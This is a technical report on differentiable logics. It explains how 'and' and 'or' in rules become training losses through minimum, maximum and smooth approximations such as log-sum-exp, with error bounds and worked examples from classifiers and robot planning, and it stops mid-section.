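# Soft minimum and maximum as "and" and "or" in logic-based training losses

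## From a written rule to a training loss

A neural network learns by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right ones on the training data. Its builders often know rules that the data only partly convey. For example, a classifier that reads the visible faces of a die from a photograph should never report a 1 and a 6 together, because those faces are on opposite sides. A differentiable logic turns such a rule into a second loss, so that ordinary gradient-based training can push the network towards obeying it. It does this by translating "and", "or" and "not" into operations on real numbers. Minimum and maximum are the most faithful choices for "and" and "or", but they give a poor training signal, so several designs replace them with smooth approximations.

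Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, note that networks rarely satisfy by default the rules that engineers later try to verify. This is the usual argument for training networks on those rules as well as on data.

### One rule, step by step

The die comes from a benchmark built for this purpose in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026). The network takes a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels and returns six numbers, y1 to y6, one per face. It counts as reporting a face when that face's number is at least 0. When three faces of a die are visible, exactly one comes from each opposite pair, so the rule for 1 and 6 is: (face 1 or face 6) and (not face 1 or not face 6).

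The translation gives every part of the rule a score, a real number that is higher the truer the part is. The score is 0 or above when the part holds and below 0 when it fails.

1. A comparison a ≥ b becomes the difference a − b. "The network reports face 1" is the comparison y1 ≥ 0, so its score is simply y1.
2. "Not" becomes a change of sign. "Not face 1" has the score −y1.
3. "Or" becomes the maximum, which gives max(y1, y6) for the first half of the rule and max(−y1, −y6) for the second.
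4. "And" becomes the minimum of those two.

The whole rule then has the score

s = min( max(y1, y6), max(−y1, −y6) ).

The clauses of an "and" or an "or" are the parts it joins. The loss is the negated score, −s. Suppose the network returns y1 = 2.0 and y6 = 0.5, so it predicts both faces. The first clause scores 2.0 and the second −0.5, so the rule scores −0.5 and the loss is 0.5. If training pushes y6 down to −1.0, the clauses score 2.0 and 1.0, and the rule holds with a score of 1.0.

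The size of the score is informative as well as its sign. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) used scores of this kind to test physical systems against timing requirements, and proved that the score is a safety margin. If the score is 1.0, both outputs of the die network can shift by any amount less than 1.0 and the rule still holds. The margin is smaller for a rule that compares two outputs, a and b, because both can move. Such a rule still holds if each output shifts by less than half of a − b.

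### Why minimum and maximum

Many operations turn two numbers into one, but order gives a reason to choose minimum for "and" and maximum for "or". In an ordered set, the greatest lower bound of two elements is the largest element less than or equal to both, and the least upper bound is the smallest element greater than or equal to both. A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair of elements has both bounds. The two truth values form a lattice with false below true, where the greatest lower bound is "and" and the least upper bound is "or". The real numbers also form a lattice, where the greatest lower bound of s and t is min(s, t) and the least upper bound is max(s, t). Minimum and maximum are therefore the same two operations as in ordinary logic, on a finer scale of truth. In this sense they give the exact score, also known as the lattice semantics.

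They obey the familiar laws too, each of which also holds with minimum and maximum swapped:

- idempotence: min(s, s) = s
- associativity: min(s, min(t, u)) = min(min(s, t), u)
- absorption: min(s, max(s, t)) = s
- distributivity: min(s, max(t, u)) = max(min(s, t), min(s, u))

In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) checked such laws with the proof assistant Rocq. Idempotence follows from absorption, so it needs no separate axiom: max(s, s) = max(s, min(s, max(s, s))) = s.

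The exact score stays the same if two engineers bracket three clauses differently, or if one of them accidentally lists the same clause twice. Because −min(s, t) = max(−s, −t), "not both faces" also gets the same score as "not the one or not the other".

### The sign of the score, and the trouble at zero

Flinkow and colleagues prove, one connective at a time, that a score of at least 0 means the rule holds. For a comparison, a − b ≥ 0 is the same statement as a ≥ b. The minimum of two scores is at least 0 exactly when both scores are, and the maximum is at least 0 exactly when at least one of them is. Changing the sign turns positive scores into negative ones and negative scores into positive ones. Each step assumes only that the parts already have the right sign, so the proof extends from comparisons to rules of any depth.

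An output of exactly 0 can make a broken rule count as satisfied. Let y1 = 2.0 and y6 = 0. The network reports both faces, since both values are at least 0, and this breaks the rule. But the second clause scores max(−2.0, 0) = 0, and the whole rule scores 0, which counts as satisfied. This happens because negation is done by changing the sign, which turns y6 ≥ 0 into y6 ≤ 0 instead of its exact opposite, y6 < 0.

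Papers differ on what a score of 0 means. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, state that the score is at least 0 if and only if the specification holds. Fainekos and Pappas more carefully claim only that a positive score proves the rule true and a negative score proves it false. A score of 0 doesn't determine whether the rule is true, because the score doesn't record whether the permitted set includes its boundary. Their example is in effect "y ≥ 0 or y ≤ 0", which is always true but scores 0 at y = 0. Flinkow and colleagues recover the full equivalence by defining the true-or-false reading of "not" to include the boundary, so a statement and its negation both count as true there.

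From here on, this report uses essentially their convention, in which a score of 0 counts as satisfied and a negated comparison includes its boundary. Anyone who needs to exclude the boundary can require a small positive margin instead. The boundary case hardly matters in training, since a network's output is rarely exactly 0, but it does matter in theorems.

### The training objective

A rule about one photograph is a weak demand. What engineers usually want is that the rule also holds for every image that differs only slightly from the photograph. Flinkow and colleagues write the whole aim as one minimisation over the network's weights θ. In the present convention, training minimises the average, over data points x̂ with label ŷ, of

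prediction loss(ŷ, f_θ(x̂)) + λ · max over x near x̂ of −s(f_θ(x)).

The first term is the ordinary loss, for instance cross-entropy, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct label. The second is the rule loss at the worst input in the neighbourhood. "Near" means that each coordinate of x is within ε of the same coordinate of x̂. For the die images ε was 4/255, or four steps on the usual brightness scale. The maximum over x follows the same reading of logic as before, since "for all x" is an "and" over infinitely many inputs and its exact score is the lowest among them.

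The weight λ needs to be chosen with some care. Cross-entropy cannot fall below 0, but −s keeps falling as the margin grows, so an optimiser can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin on a rule that the network already satisfies. Slusarz and colleagues warn that a score with this unbounded range needs rescaling before it is added to an ordinary loss. Flinkow and colleagues set λ in proportion to the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, so that neither term dominates.

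Training can't try every x in the neighbourhood of x̂, so it uses projected gradient descent to search for a bad one. The gradient of the rule loss with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. The search starts in the neighbourhood and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the rule loss. It then projects the image back into the neighbourhood by resetting any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. The search repeats these steps a fixed number of times. Training then holds the resulting image fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss there. The search may miss the worst case, so failing to find an x that breaks the rule doesn't prove that none exists.

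Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, describe the procedure as a game between an optimiser, which proposes weights, and an adversary, which looks for counterexamples. They also explain why it is better to enforce the size of the neighbourhood directly, by projection, than to include it in the loss. If "x is within ε of x̂" were another clause in the loss, its values could be on a very different scale from those of the network's outputs, and gradient steps would tend to correct one and leave the other largely unchanged.

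### Why the exact minimum trains badly

Now the rule for the die has three clauses: not both 1 and 6, not both 2 and 5, and not both 3 and 4. Early in training, all six outputs might be positive, so all three clauses would fail.

| Opposite faces | Outputs | Clause score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 4.0 and 3.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 and 5 | 3.5 and 2.9 | −2.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.8 and 1.0 | −1.0 |

The exact score is −3.0. Its gradient with respect to the three clause scores is (1, 0, 0), so only the worst clause receives any gradient. Within that clause, the maximum passes the gradient only to y6, and the other five outputs receive none. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, call such functions single-passing and prove that any composition of single-passing functions is also single-passing. A rule with hundreds of clauses, however they are nested,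 therefore still passes gradient to only one output, although the computer has to evaluate the whole rule to find which one.

Suppose each step could move the selected output by 0.2. The first step raises the first clause from −3.0 to −2.8. The second clause, at −2.9, is now the worst, so the gradient jumps to (0, 1, 0), though the scores have barely changed. The two clauses take turns until they reach the third clause's score. Bringing all three to 0 takes 35 steps, but would take 15 if every failing clause moved at every step. In a real network the outputs share weights, so a step that raises the first clause's score can lower the third's, and the exact score does not reflect that drop until the third clause becomes the worst. When two clauses tie for the lowest score, the minimum has no gradient, because raising either one alone leaves it unchanged while lowering either one reduces it.

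Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. They encountered it in reinforcement learning for robots, where the score serves as a reward and the learner explores by trying small changes. Improving any clause other than the worst doesn't change the reward, so the learner gets no signal that the change was useful. They instead ask for a property called shadow-lifting, which means that improving one clause should raise the score of the "and" even when the other clauses are just as bad.

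If the worst clause fails, the rule fails, so in principle work on that clause is never wasted. But the minimum sends gradient only to that clause, which is sometimes a poor one to train on. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a rule that all ravens are black, applied to a set of images that includes a raven covered in red paint. The minimum over all images puts the entire gradient on that bird. I think the same narrowness hurts the search for bad inputs, which works on whichever clause is already worst and can miss another that would have been easier to break.

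### Other translations, other signs

DL2, by Fischer and colleagues, avoids minimum and maximum altogether. Its losses are never negative, and 0 means "satisfied". It adds the losses of clauses under "and" and multiplies them under "or". A sum of such losses is 0 only if every part is, and a product is 0 if any part is, so the total is 0 exactly when the rule holds. Every failing clause of an "and" now receives a gradient. But a clause that appears twice counts twice, and a loss of 0 doesn't show by how much the rule is satisfied. The loss is also flat where it is 0, so a search that tries to raise it from there has no gradient to follow. Fischer and colleagues avoid this by having their adversary lower the loss of the negated rule instead. DL2 has no numerical operation for "not", so the translation first pushes each negation down to the comparisons. *Differentiable Logics*, the documentation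 of Vehicle, a tool that compiles rules into losses, illustrates why with an example logic that adds and multiplies as DL2 does but negates x as 1/x. In that logic, a failed rule with loss 0.5 has a negation with loss 2, so both count as false.

Fuzzy logics keep truth values between 0 and 1, with 1 for fully true. The Gödel version uses minimum and maximum, so it has the shadowing problem. The product version multiplies truth values for "and", which shrinks each clause's gradient when the other clauses have low values. The Łukasiewicz version of "and" adds the values of the n clauses, subtracts n − 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. Van Krieken and colleagues calculate that its gradient is nonzero on only 1/n! of the possible inputs, which is 1/6 for three clauses and 1/120 for five.

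These choices make formulas hard to transfer from one paper to another. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, reverse DL2's sign to match other logics. Flinkow and colleagues treat smaller values as truer, so their "and" tends to the maximum.

| Source | What counts as satisfied | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention used here | 0 or above | minimum | maximum |
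| Fischer and colleagues | exactly 0, violations positive | sum | product |
| Ślusarz and colleagues, for DL2 | exactly 0, violations negative | sum | minus the product |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 1 | minimum | maximum |
| Flinkow and colleagues, exact limit | 0 or below | maximum | minimum |

A reader who copies a soft minimum from the last of these as an "and" will train the network on an "or".

Smoothing is the less drastic remedy. It approximates the minimum and maximum with functions that have no sudden switches, usually log-sum-exp or one of its relatives. The worst clause of an "and" still receives the largest share of the gradient, but clauses that score almost as badly receive nearly as much. A sharpness parameter, p, sets how quickly the shares shrink as clauses score better. As p grows, the soft score approaches the exact one, and shadowing returns.

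## The formulas for soft conjunction and disjunction

Most soft connectives in use come from three formulas: log-sum-exp, log-mean-exp and the softmax-weighted mean. Each takes n scores, s_1 to s_n, and a positive sharpness p, and starts by computing exp(p·s_i) for every score. The exponential stretches the differences between the scores, so the highest score counts for more as p grows.

A soft "or" can be turned into a soft "and" by negating the scores, applying the soft "or", and negating the result, just as the minimum of some scores is the negated maximum of the negated scores. If the soft "or" overestimates the exact "or", the resulting soft "and" underestimates the exact "and", with the same largest error.

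### Log-sum-exp

The log-sum-exp connectives are

soft "or" = (1/p) log( exp(p·s1) + … + exp(p·sn) )

soft "and" = −(1/p) log( exp(−p·s1) + … + exp(−p·sn) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. To see how far the soft "or" can stray from the exact one, let M be the highest score. The sum includes exp(p·M) and its other terms are positive, so it is at least exp(p·M). None of its n terms is larger than exp(p·M), so it is at most n·exp(p·M). Taking logarithms and dividing by p gives

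M ≤ soft "or" ≤ M + (log n)/p.

This short argument appears in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017), and *A Differentiable Bayesian Relaxation for Latent Partial-Order Inference* (2026) has the mirrored proof for "and". If m is the lowest score, then

m − (log n)/p ≤ soft "and" ≤ m.

Within these limits, the error depends on the gaps between the scores. Taking exp(p·M) out of the sum as a common factor gives

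soft "or" = M + (1/p) log( 1 + Σ exp(−p·(M − s_i)) ),

where Σ now adds up the other n − 1 clauses. If all the clauses tie, every term is 1 and the error is the full (log n)/p. For two tied clauses that is 0.693/p. If one of the two leads by 3/p, the error drops to 0.049/p.

The factored form is also the one to program. In single precision, exp(x) overflows once x passes about 88, so at p = 100 a score of 0.9 makes the first formula overflow. The soft "and" can underflow instead. If every score is 2, exp(−200) rounds to 0, and taking the logarithm of 0 gives an infinite margin instead of a modest one. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the standard fix, which is to subtract the largest exponent from every exponent and add it back after taking the logarithm. The largest term is then exp(0) = 1, so nothing overflows.

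Flinkow and colleagues use this pair for "and" and "or" in their quantitative linear logic (QLL), partly because machine learning already relies on log-sum-exp, most familiarly in cross-entropy. The rule that the true class c must score at least as high as every class j has one clause, y_c − y_j, per class. The soft "and" of these clauses at p = 1 is −log Σ exp(y_j − y_c), and its negation is exactly the cross-entropy loss usually used to train classifiers.

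### Log-mean-exp

Log-mean-exp replaces the sum with an average:

soft "or" = (1/p) log( (exp(p·s1) + … + exp(p·sn)) / n ).

This is log-sum-exp minus the constant (log n)/p, so its bounds follow by subtraction. The "or" lies between M − (log n)/p and M, and the "and" lies between m and m + (log n)/p. Reinforcement learning researchers call the "or" mellowmax and the "and" mellowmin.

The error band is as wide as before, but log-mean-exp is exact when all the clauses tie and least accurate when one clause scores far above the rest. This is a problem for "or", because often only one of many alternatives is true. Suppose a rule requires that at least one of 1,000 images shows a 6. One image satisfies it with a score of 0.5, and the others score far lower. At p = 10 the formula subtracts (log 1000)/10, or 0.69, and returns about −0.19, a negative score even though the rule holds.

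### The softmax-weighted mean

The third formula averages the scores themselves, with weights that favour the high ones:

soft "or" = Σ w_i·s_i, where w_i = exp(p·s_i) / (exp(p·s1) + … + exp(p·sn)).

For "and", the weights are proportional to exp(−p·s_i), so lower scores count more. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers it averages, so the "or" never exceeds the highest score, M, and the "and" never falls below the lowest, m.

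With two clauses, the largest error takes a few lines to find. Let d be the gap between the scores. The lower clause has the weight 1/(1 + exp(p·d)), so the average falls short of the maximum by

d / (1 + exp(p·d)).

The shortfall is 0 at a tie and almost 0 when the gap is wide, because the lower clause then has hardly any weight, so it peaks somewhere in between. Substituting u = p·d turns the expression into (1/p)·u/(1 + e^u). Its derivative is 0 where 1 + e^u = u·e^u, at u ≈ 1.278, and there u/(1 + e^u) equals e^(−u), or about 0.278. The largest error is therefore about 0.28/p, two fifths of the largest log-sum-exp error for two clauses.

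The calculation extends to n clauses. Let the error be E/p, and let u_i be p times the gap between the highest score and the score of clause i. The definition of the weighted mean rearranges to E = Σ (u_i − E)·exp(−u_i), where the sum runs over the n − 1 lower clauses. Each term is largest at u_i = E + 1, so in the worst case all the lower clauses have the same score. The largest E therefore satisfies E·e^E = (n − 1)/e. The table lists the largest errors as multiples of 1/p.

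| Clauses | Log-sum-exp or log-mean-exp | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.63 |

An identity in *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (2017), a reinforcement learning paper, ties the three formulas together. Let H be the entropy of the weights, −Σ w_i log w_i. It is 0 when one clause has all the weight and log n when all the clauses share it equally. For "or",

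weighted mean − log-mean-exp = (log n − H)/p.

Adding (log n)/p to log-mean-exp gives log-sum-exp, so log-sum-exp is the weighted mean plus H/p. The H/p term raises the score when there are several good alternatives, and raises it most when they are equally good. Since H lies between 0 and log n, the formulas for "or" always have the same order, from lowest to highest: log-mean-exp, weighted mean, exact maximum, log-sum-exp. For "and" the order reverses.

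### Power sums and power means

Some logics use positive truth values instead of scores that can have either sign. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, develop the proof theory of QLL with truth values from 0 to infinity. Their "or" is a power sum and their "and" is a harmonic power sum:

"or" = (t1^p + … + tn^p)^(1/p)

"and" = (t1^(−p) + … + tn^(−p))^(−1/p).

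As p grows, these tend to the maximum and the minimum.

They are the log-sum-exp connectives in different units. Put t_i = exp(s_i), so that t_i^p = exp(p·s_i), and take the logarithm of the power sum:

log (t1^p + … + tn^p)^(1/p) = (1/p) log( exp(p·s1) + … + exp(p·sn) ).

The harmonic power sum becomes the soft "and" in the same way. The threshold of truth moves from a score of 0 to a truth value of 1. Dividing the sum inside the brackets by n gives a power mean, whose logarithm is log-mean-exp. Additive errors become factors, so a power sum lies between the largest truth value and n^(1/p) times that value, while a power mean lies between n^(−1/p) times the largest truth value and the largest truth value. At p = 1, the "or" is ordinary addition and the "and" is the formula for electrical resistances in parallel.

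Capucci and colleagues also show that, for finite p and q, raising every truth value to the power p/q converts the logic with sharpness p into the one with sharpness q. On scores, multiplying p by 10 has the same effect as multiplying every score by 10 and dividing the result by 10. A value of p therefore means little without the scale of the scores, and the useful number is p times the typical gap between clause scores. For example, a setting of 20 that works for probabilities between 0 and 1 could be close to the exact minimum for a network whose outputs run into the tens.

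### Three clauses at three settings

Take clauses with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The exact "and" is 0.2 and the exact "or" is 1.0.

At p = 10, the exponential terms in the soft "and" for the three clauses are exp(−2) = 0.13534, exp(−3) = 0.04979 and exp(−10) = 0.00005. Their sum is 0.18517 and its logarithm is −1.686, so log-sum-exp gives 0.169. Log-mean-exp adds (log 3)/10, or 0.110, and gives 0.279. In the weighted mean, the first clause has about 73.1% of the weight, the second 26.9% and the third 0.02%, so the result is 0.227.

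| Formula | "And", p = 1 | "And", p = 10 | "And", p = 100 | "Or", p = 1 | "Or", p = 10 | "Or", p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | −0.656 | 0.169 | 0.200 | 1.666 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Log-mean-exp | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.211 | 0.567 | 0.890 | 0.989 |
| Weighted mean | 0.391 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Exact | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the p = 1 column for "and", log-sum-exp gives a negative score even though all three clauses of the rule hold. The gaps between the clause scores are smaller than 1/p, so the clauses are almost tied in the formula, and it subtracts nearly the full log 3. The results of the other two formulas have moved towards the plain average of the clause scores, which is 0.5.

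As p falls towards 0, log-mean-exp and the weighted mean converge on that average, but log-sum-exp doesn't, because its (log n)/p term grows without limit. At p = 0.1, its soft "and" of these scores is already about −10.5. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone offer both log-sum-exp and the weighted mean in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, and remark that a sharpness near 0 gives the mean, but this is true only of the weighted mean. Someone who starts training with log-sum-exp at a very low sharpness, expecting an average, would get a large constant offset instead.

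At p = 100, log-sum-exp and the weighted mean are both within 0.00001 of the exact "and", while log-mean-exp is off by 0.011. When one clause is clearly the worst, the errors of the first two formulas shrink exponentially as p rises, but the error of log-mean-exp shrinks only in proportion to 1/p. Reducing the log-mean-exp error to 0.001 on these scores would require a p of about 1,100.

### Whether a better soft maximum exists

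*An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (Samakhoana and Grimmer, 2025) shows that an equally smooth formula could not reduce the (log n)/p error by much. The smoothness condition is that if no score moves by more than h, the absolute changes in the gradient's components add up to at most p·h. Log-sum-exp with sharpness p meets this condition. Any convex function that meets it and never falls below the maximum must exceed the maximum somewhere by at least about 0.81·(log n)/p when n is large.

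Log-sum-exp is therefore within about a fifth of the best possible, but it isn't the best for any n. For two clauses, the lowest achievable worst-case error is 0.5/p, compared with 0.693/p for log-sum-exp. For three clauses, it is 0.889/p, compared with 1.099/p. The result also depends on the measure of smoothness. If both the scores and the gradients are measured by Euclidean length, the best error stays below a constant regardless of the number of clauses, and log-sum-exp is much further from the optimum.

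The weighted mean's 0.28/p beats the two-clause limit, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because the weighted mean isn't convex. The lack of convexity may matter little for a neural network, since the loss isn't convex in the weights anyway. It matters more in planning and control, where some solvers rely on information about which way each constraint curves.

### Truth values with a ceiling

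All these formulas work when scores can be any real number. Many logics allow only a limited range of scores, and a formula may be unusable if its error can push the result above or below that range.

Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023) encountered this problem in Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that trains networks on rules with truth values between 0 and 1. In *logLTN*, they moved the whole calculation to logarithms, so a fully true statement has the value 0 and any other has a negative value. This differs from the convention used so far, in which every score from 0 upwards counts as satisfied. Their "and" multiplies truth values, which means adding their logarithms, so it isn't a soft minimum. Their "or" is a smoothed maximum.

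Log-sum-exp is the obvious candidate for "or", but it overestimates the maximum and can give a truth value above 1. For example, if two alternatives each have a truth value of 0.9, their logarithms are both −0.105, and log-sum-exp at p = 1 returns −0.105 + 0.693 = 0.588, which corresponds to a truth value of 1.8. Badreddine and colleagues therefore chose log-mean-exp, which can't exceed its largest input. They use it for "or" and for "there exists", which is an "or" over all the objects in a batch.

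They tested the choice by changing only the operator used for "there exists". In the first task, a network sorted 801 gene-expression samples into five clusters using only rules, such as "every sample belongs to some cluster" and "every cluster contains some sample". In the second, a network learned to read handwritten digits with only the sums of pairs of two-digit numbers as labels. The clustering score is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the known cancer types and about 0 for a random clustering. The other columns give test accuracy in percent.

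| Operator for "there exists" | Clustering | Digit sums, 1,500 training samples | Digit sums, 15,000 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mean-exp | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 88.3 ± 0.8 | 95.6 ± 0.5 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 75.4 ± 30.0 | 95.3 ± 0.5 |
| Exact maximum | 0.35 ± 0.17 | 48.4 ± 36.8 | 80.8 ± 32.6 |

The results strongly support smoothing, since the exact maximum does worst in every column, but the case for log-mean-exp over log-sum-exp is weaker because the two differ clearly in only one column. There, the average covers five runs, and the very large spread suggests that one or two of them collapsed. Badreddine and colleagues suspect that the missing ceiling caused this, but they don't establish it. They also report log-truths as high as 5 with log-sum-exp, equivalent to a truth value of about 150, which is useless as a degree of truth even where the network learns well.

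Log-mean-exp has a drawback of its own, because it can give a true statement a low truth value. Suppose one of the 801 samples certainly belongs to a cluster and the rest certainly don't. The statement "this cluster contains some sample" is then true, but log-mean-exp at p = 1 gives it a truth value of only 1/801, because it takes the logarithm of the plain average of the truth values. A higher p raises this value toward 1. Badreddine and colleagues recommend changing p during training, to balance exploring alternatives early with committing to one later.

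They made a related change to "for all", replacing its sum over the batch with an average, because the sum grew with the number of objects and outweighed the "there exists" rules. Without that change the clustering score fell to 0.36, about as low as with the exact maximum.

### Attention weights as connectives

The weighted mean of truth values between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1, so it suits both "and" and "or". *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) uses it to learn logical rules from examples, such as the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. For each rule, the system learns whether to include, negate or leave out each of many candidate conditions. It uses a weighted-mean "and" to combine the conditions within a rule, and a weighted-mean "or" to combine alternative rules. The weights are a softmax, as in transformer attention, with a sharpness of 20.

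They mainly object to using the product as "and". Ten conditions with truth values of 0.9 have a product of 0.35, although their minimum is 0.9. The weighted mean returns 0.9. When the values differ, it is higher than the minimum, but for two conditions the error at p = 20 is at most 0.014. Log-sum-exp would also be unsuitable here, because ten conditions at 0.05 would give an "and" of −0.07.

Sharifi and colleagues prove that the weighted "and" never falls below the minimum, and that for a large enough p it comes closer to the minimum than the product does. The second result needs an extra condition, because for truth values of 0.5 and 1 the product already equals the minimum, and no finite p can improve on that. In the matching proof for "or", they mistakenly place the product version, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), below the maximum. That expression equals a + b(1 − a), so it is never less than a,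 and they correctly describe it as an overestimate in their numerical comparison. The conclusion still holds if "error" means distance from the maximum and the maximum is below 1.

The system is further from an exact minimum than the error bound suggests, for two reasons. First, a condition that the system leaves out enters the "and" with the value 1. This has no effect on a minimum or a product, but it raises a weighted mean: one condition at 0.9 alongside nineteen left-out ones scores 0.97. Second, the system passes each result through a steep S-shaped function centred on 0.5, which turns 0.6 into 0.73 and 1 into 0.993. This pushes results towards 0 or 1, which suits rule learning, but the output no longer estimates the minimum, so a margin is better read from the value before this step.

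### Choices in robot planning

Robotics engineers have used these formulas heavily because they write requirements in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about quantities that change over time. "Always avoid the obstacle" is an "and" over every time step, and "eventually reach the goal" is an "or". *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) provides a library that scores such rules and computes their gradients, and users can choose between log-sum-exp and the weighted mean. The paper describes it as common practice in deep learning to change the sharpness during training so that the approximation is more accurate towards the end.

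These sources use "softmax" and "temperature" differently. Kapoor and colleagues call the weighted mean "softmax", while the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* uses that word for log-sum-exp, and most machine learning libraries use it for the weights alone. Temperature multiplies the scores in STLCG++, so raising it makes the connective sharper, but it divides them in the textbook, so raising it makes the connective softer. Before copying a temperature setting, it's worth evaluating the formula on two unequal scores to see whether a higher temperature sharpens or softens the connective.

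*STLCCP* (Takayama, Hashimoto and Ohtsuka, 2025) compared all three formulas for a robot path planner. The planner needed an "or" that never overstates the exact score, so that a plan with a good soft score would meet its requirements. This excluded log-sum-exp. The solver also needed the formula to curve in a known direction, which excluded the weighted mean and left only log-mean-exp. The method uses log-mean-exp for "or" alone, because it splits each "and" into separate constraints that need no smoothing.

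Takayama and colleagues needed a sharpness p of about 1,000 with log-mean-exp, whereas 10 had been enough with log-sum-exp, because log-mean-exp can introduce too much error at lower values. In one of their scenarios, the robot must reach either of two regions at some point in 50 time steps. This is an "or" over roughly 100 alternatives, and the best achievable score is 0.5. At p = 10, log-mean-exp can lower that score by up to (log 100)/10, or 0.46, which is almost the whole margin. At p = 1,000, it lowers the score by less than 0.005. At that sharpness, however, the formula is nearly the exact connective again, and they found that the planner more easily became stuck in poor solutions. They therefore added a warm start, which gives the solver a better initial guess.

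## How far the soft score is from the exact one

A single log-sum-exp connective with n clauses is off by at most (log n)/p. But most useful rules nest connectives, so the outer one takes in scores that are already slightly wrong. Rules about time show this effect well because each level can have hundreds of clauses.

### Rules about signals over time

In signal temporal logic, a comparison such as "the arm is at least 0.5 metres from the person" has a score at each time step. "Always" and "eventually" take the minimum and maximum of these scores, usually over a limited window of steps. A third operator, "until", uses both. "A until B" holds if B holds at some step in the window and A holds at every step up to then. For each step in the window, the operator takes the minimum of B's score at that step and A's scores up to and including it. It then takes the maximum of these minimums.

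*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) uses "until" for a robot arm that must stay out of the zone a person reaches into until the arm has picked up a part.

The operators can nest to any depth. Take the rule "at each of 100 steps, the robot reaches the goal within the next 20". Let g_t be the score for being in the goal region at step t, and count the current step as the first of the 20. The exact score is

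min over t = 0, …, 99 of ( max over k = 0, …, 19 of g_{t+k} ).

### How the errors add up

The exact minimum and maximum never enlarge an error in their inputs. Suppose the lowest of several scores is m, and each score then shifts by at most δ. Every score is still at least m − δ, and the one that was lowest is at most m + δ, so the new minimum is within δ of m. The same argument works for the maximum. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, prove a version that tracks upward and downward shifts separately.

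The bound for a nested rule follows by induction, working outwards from the comparisons. A comparison has no smoothing error. Now take an "and" of n clauses whose soft scores s̃ are each within E of their exact scores s. Then

|min(s) − softmin(s̃)| ≤ |min(s) − min(s̃)| + |min(s̃) − softmin(s̃)| ≤ E + (log n)/p.

The first part is the error that the clauses bring with them, which the exact minimum can't enlarge. The second is the new error from smoothing this one connective. An "or" works the same way, so each level adds its own term and the total error is at most

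(Σ log n_level)/p.

Damera and colleagues show that if the branches of a rule differ in shape, the bound is the largest such sum along any path from the outermost connective down to a comparison. Errors in the comparisons do not grow as they pass through the rule. When Welikala and colleagues assumed that sensor noise could shift each comparison by 0.01, the final bound widened by only 0.01 in each direction.

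For the goal rule, the error is at most (log 100 + log 20)/p, or 7.60/p, which is 0.76 at p = 10. Since log 100 + log 20 = log 2000, a single connective with 2,000 clauses has the same bound. When all the branches have the same shape, the bound therefore depends only on p and the total number of comparisons, regardless of nesting. Doubling that number adds 0.69/p.

The bound can be tighter if it accounts for the direction of each error. Log-sum-exp lowers every "and" and raises every "or", so the errors partly cancel. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) gives a two-sided bound. The soft score is at most Σ (log n)/p below the exact score, summing over the "and" levels, and at most Σ (log n)/p above it, summing over the "or" levels. At p = 10, the soft score of the goal rule is therefore between 0.46 too low and 0.30 too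 high, a range of width 0.76.

The full 0.76 matters when every level errs in the same direction. This happens when log-sum-exp is used for "and" and log-mean-exp for "or", because the soft score then never exceeds the exact one. The induction requires only a one-level bound that holds for every input, so it also covers the other formulas. The table gives the limits for the goal rule.

| Formulas | Furthest below the exact score, p = 10 | Furthest above, p = 10 | p for an error of at most 0.05 |
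|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp for both | 0.46 | 0.30 | 93 |
| Log-mean-exp for both | 0.30 | 0.46 | 93 |
| Weighted mean for both | 0.15 | 0.26 | 53 |
| Log-sum-exp "and", log-mean-exp "or" | 0.76 | 0 | 153 |

The log n terms come from these particular formulas, and nesting doesn't require them. Damera and colleagues use a soft "or" whose error stays below a fixed limit for any number of clauses. It finds the weights that maximise the weighted average of the scores minus a penalty, (γ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, and then adds the constant γ/(2n). The penalty favours spreading the weight over several clauses, and γ has the same role as 1/p. The result is never above the exact "or" and never more than γ/2 below it, and the error of the matching "and" is also at most γ/2. The goal rule has two levels, so its error is less than γ. With γ set to 0.05, the error would stay under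 0.05 even with 10,000 steps instead of 100.

### Levels that merge and levels that don't

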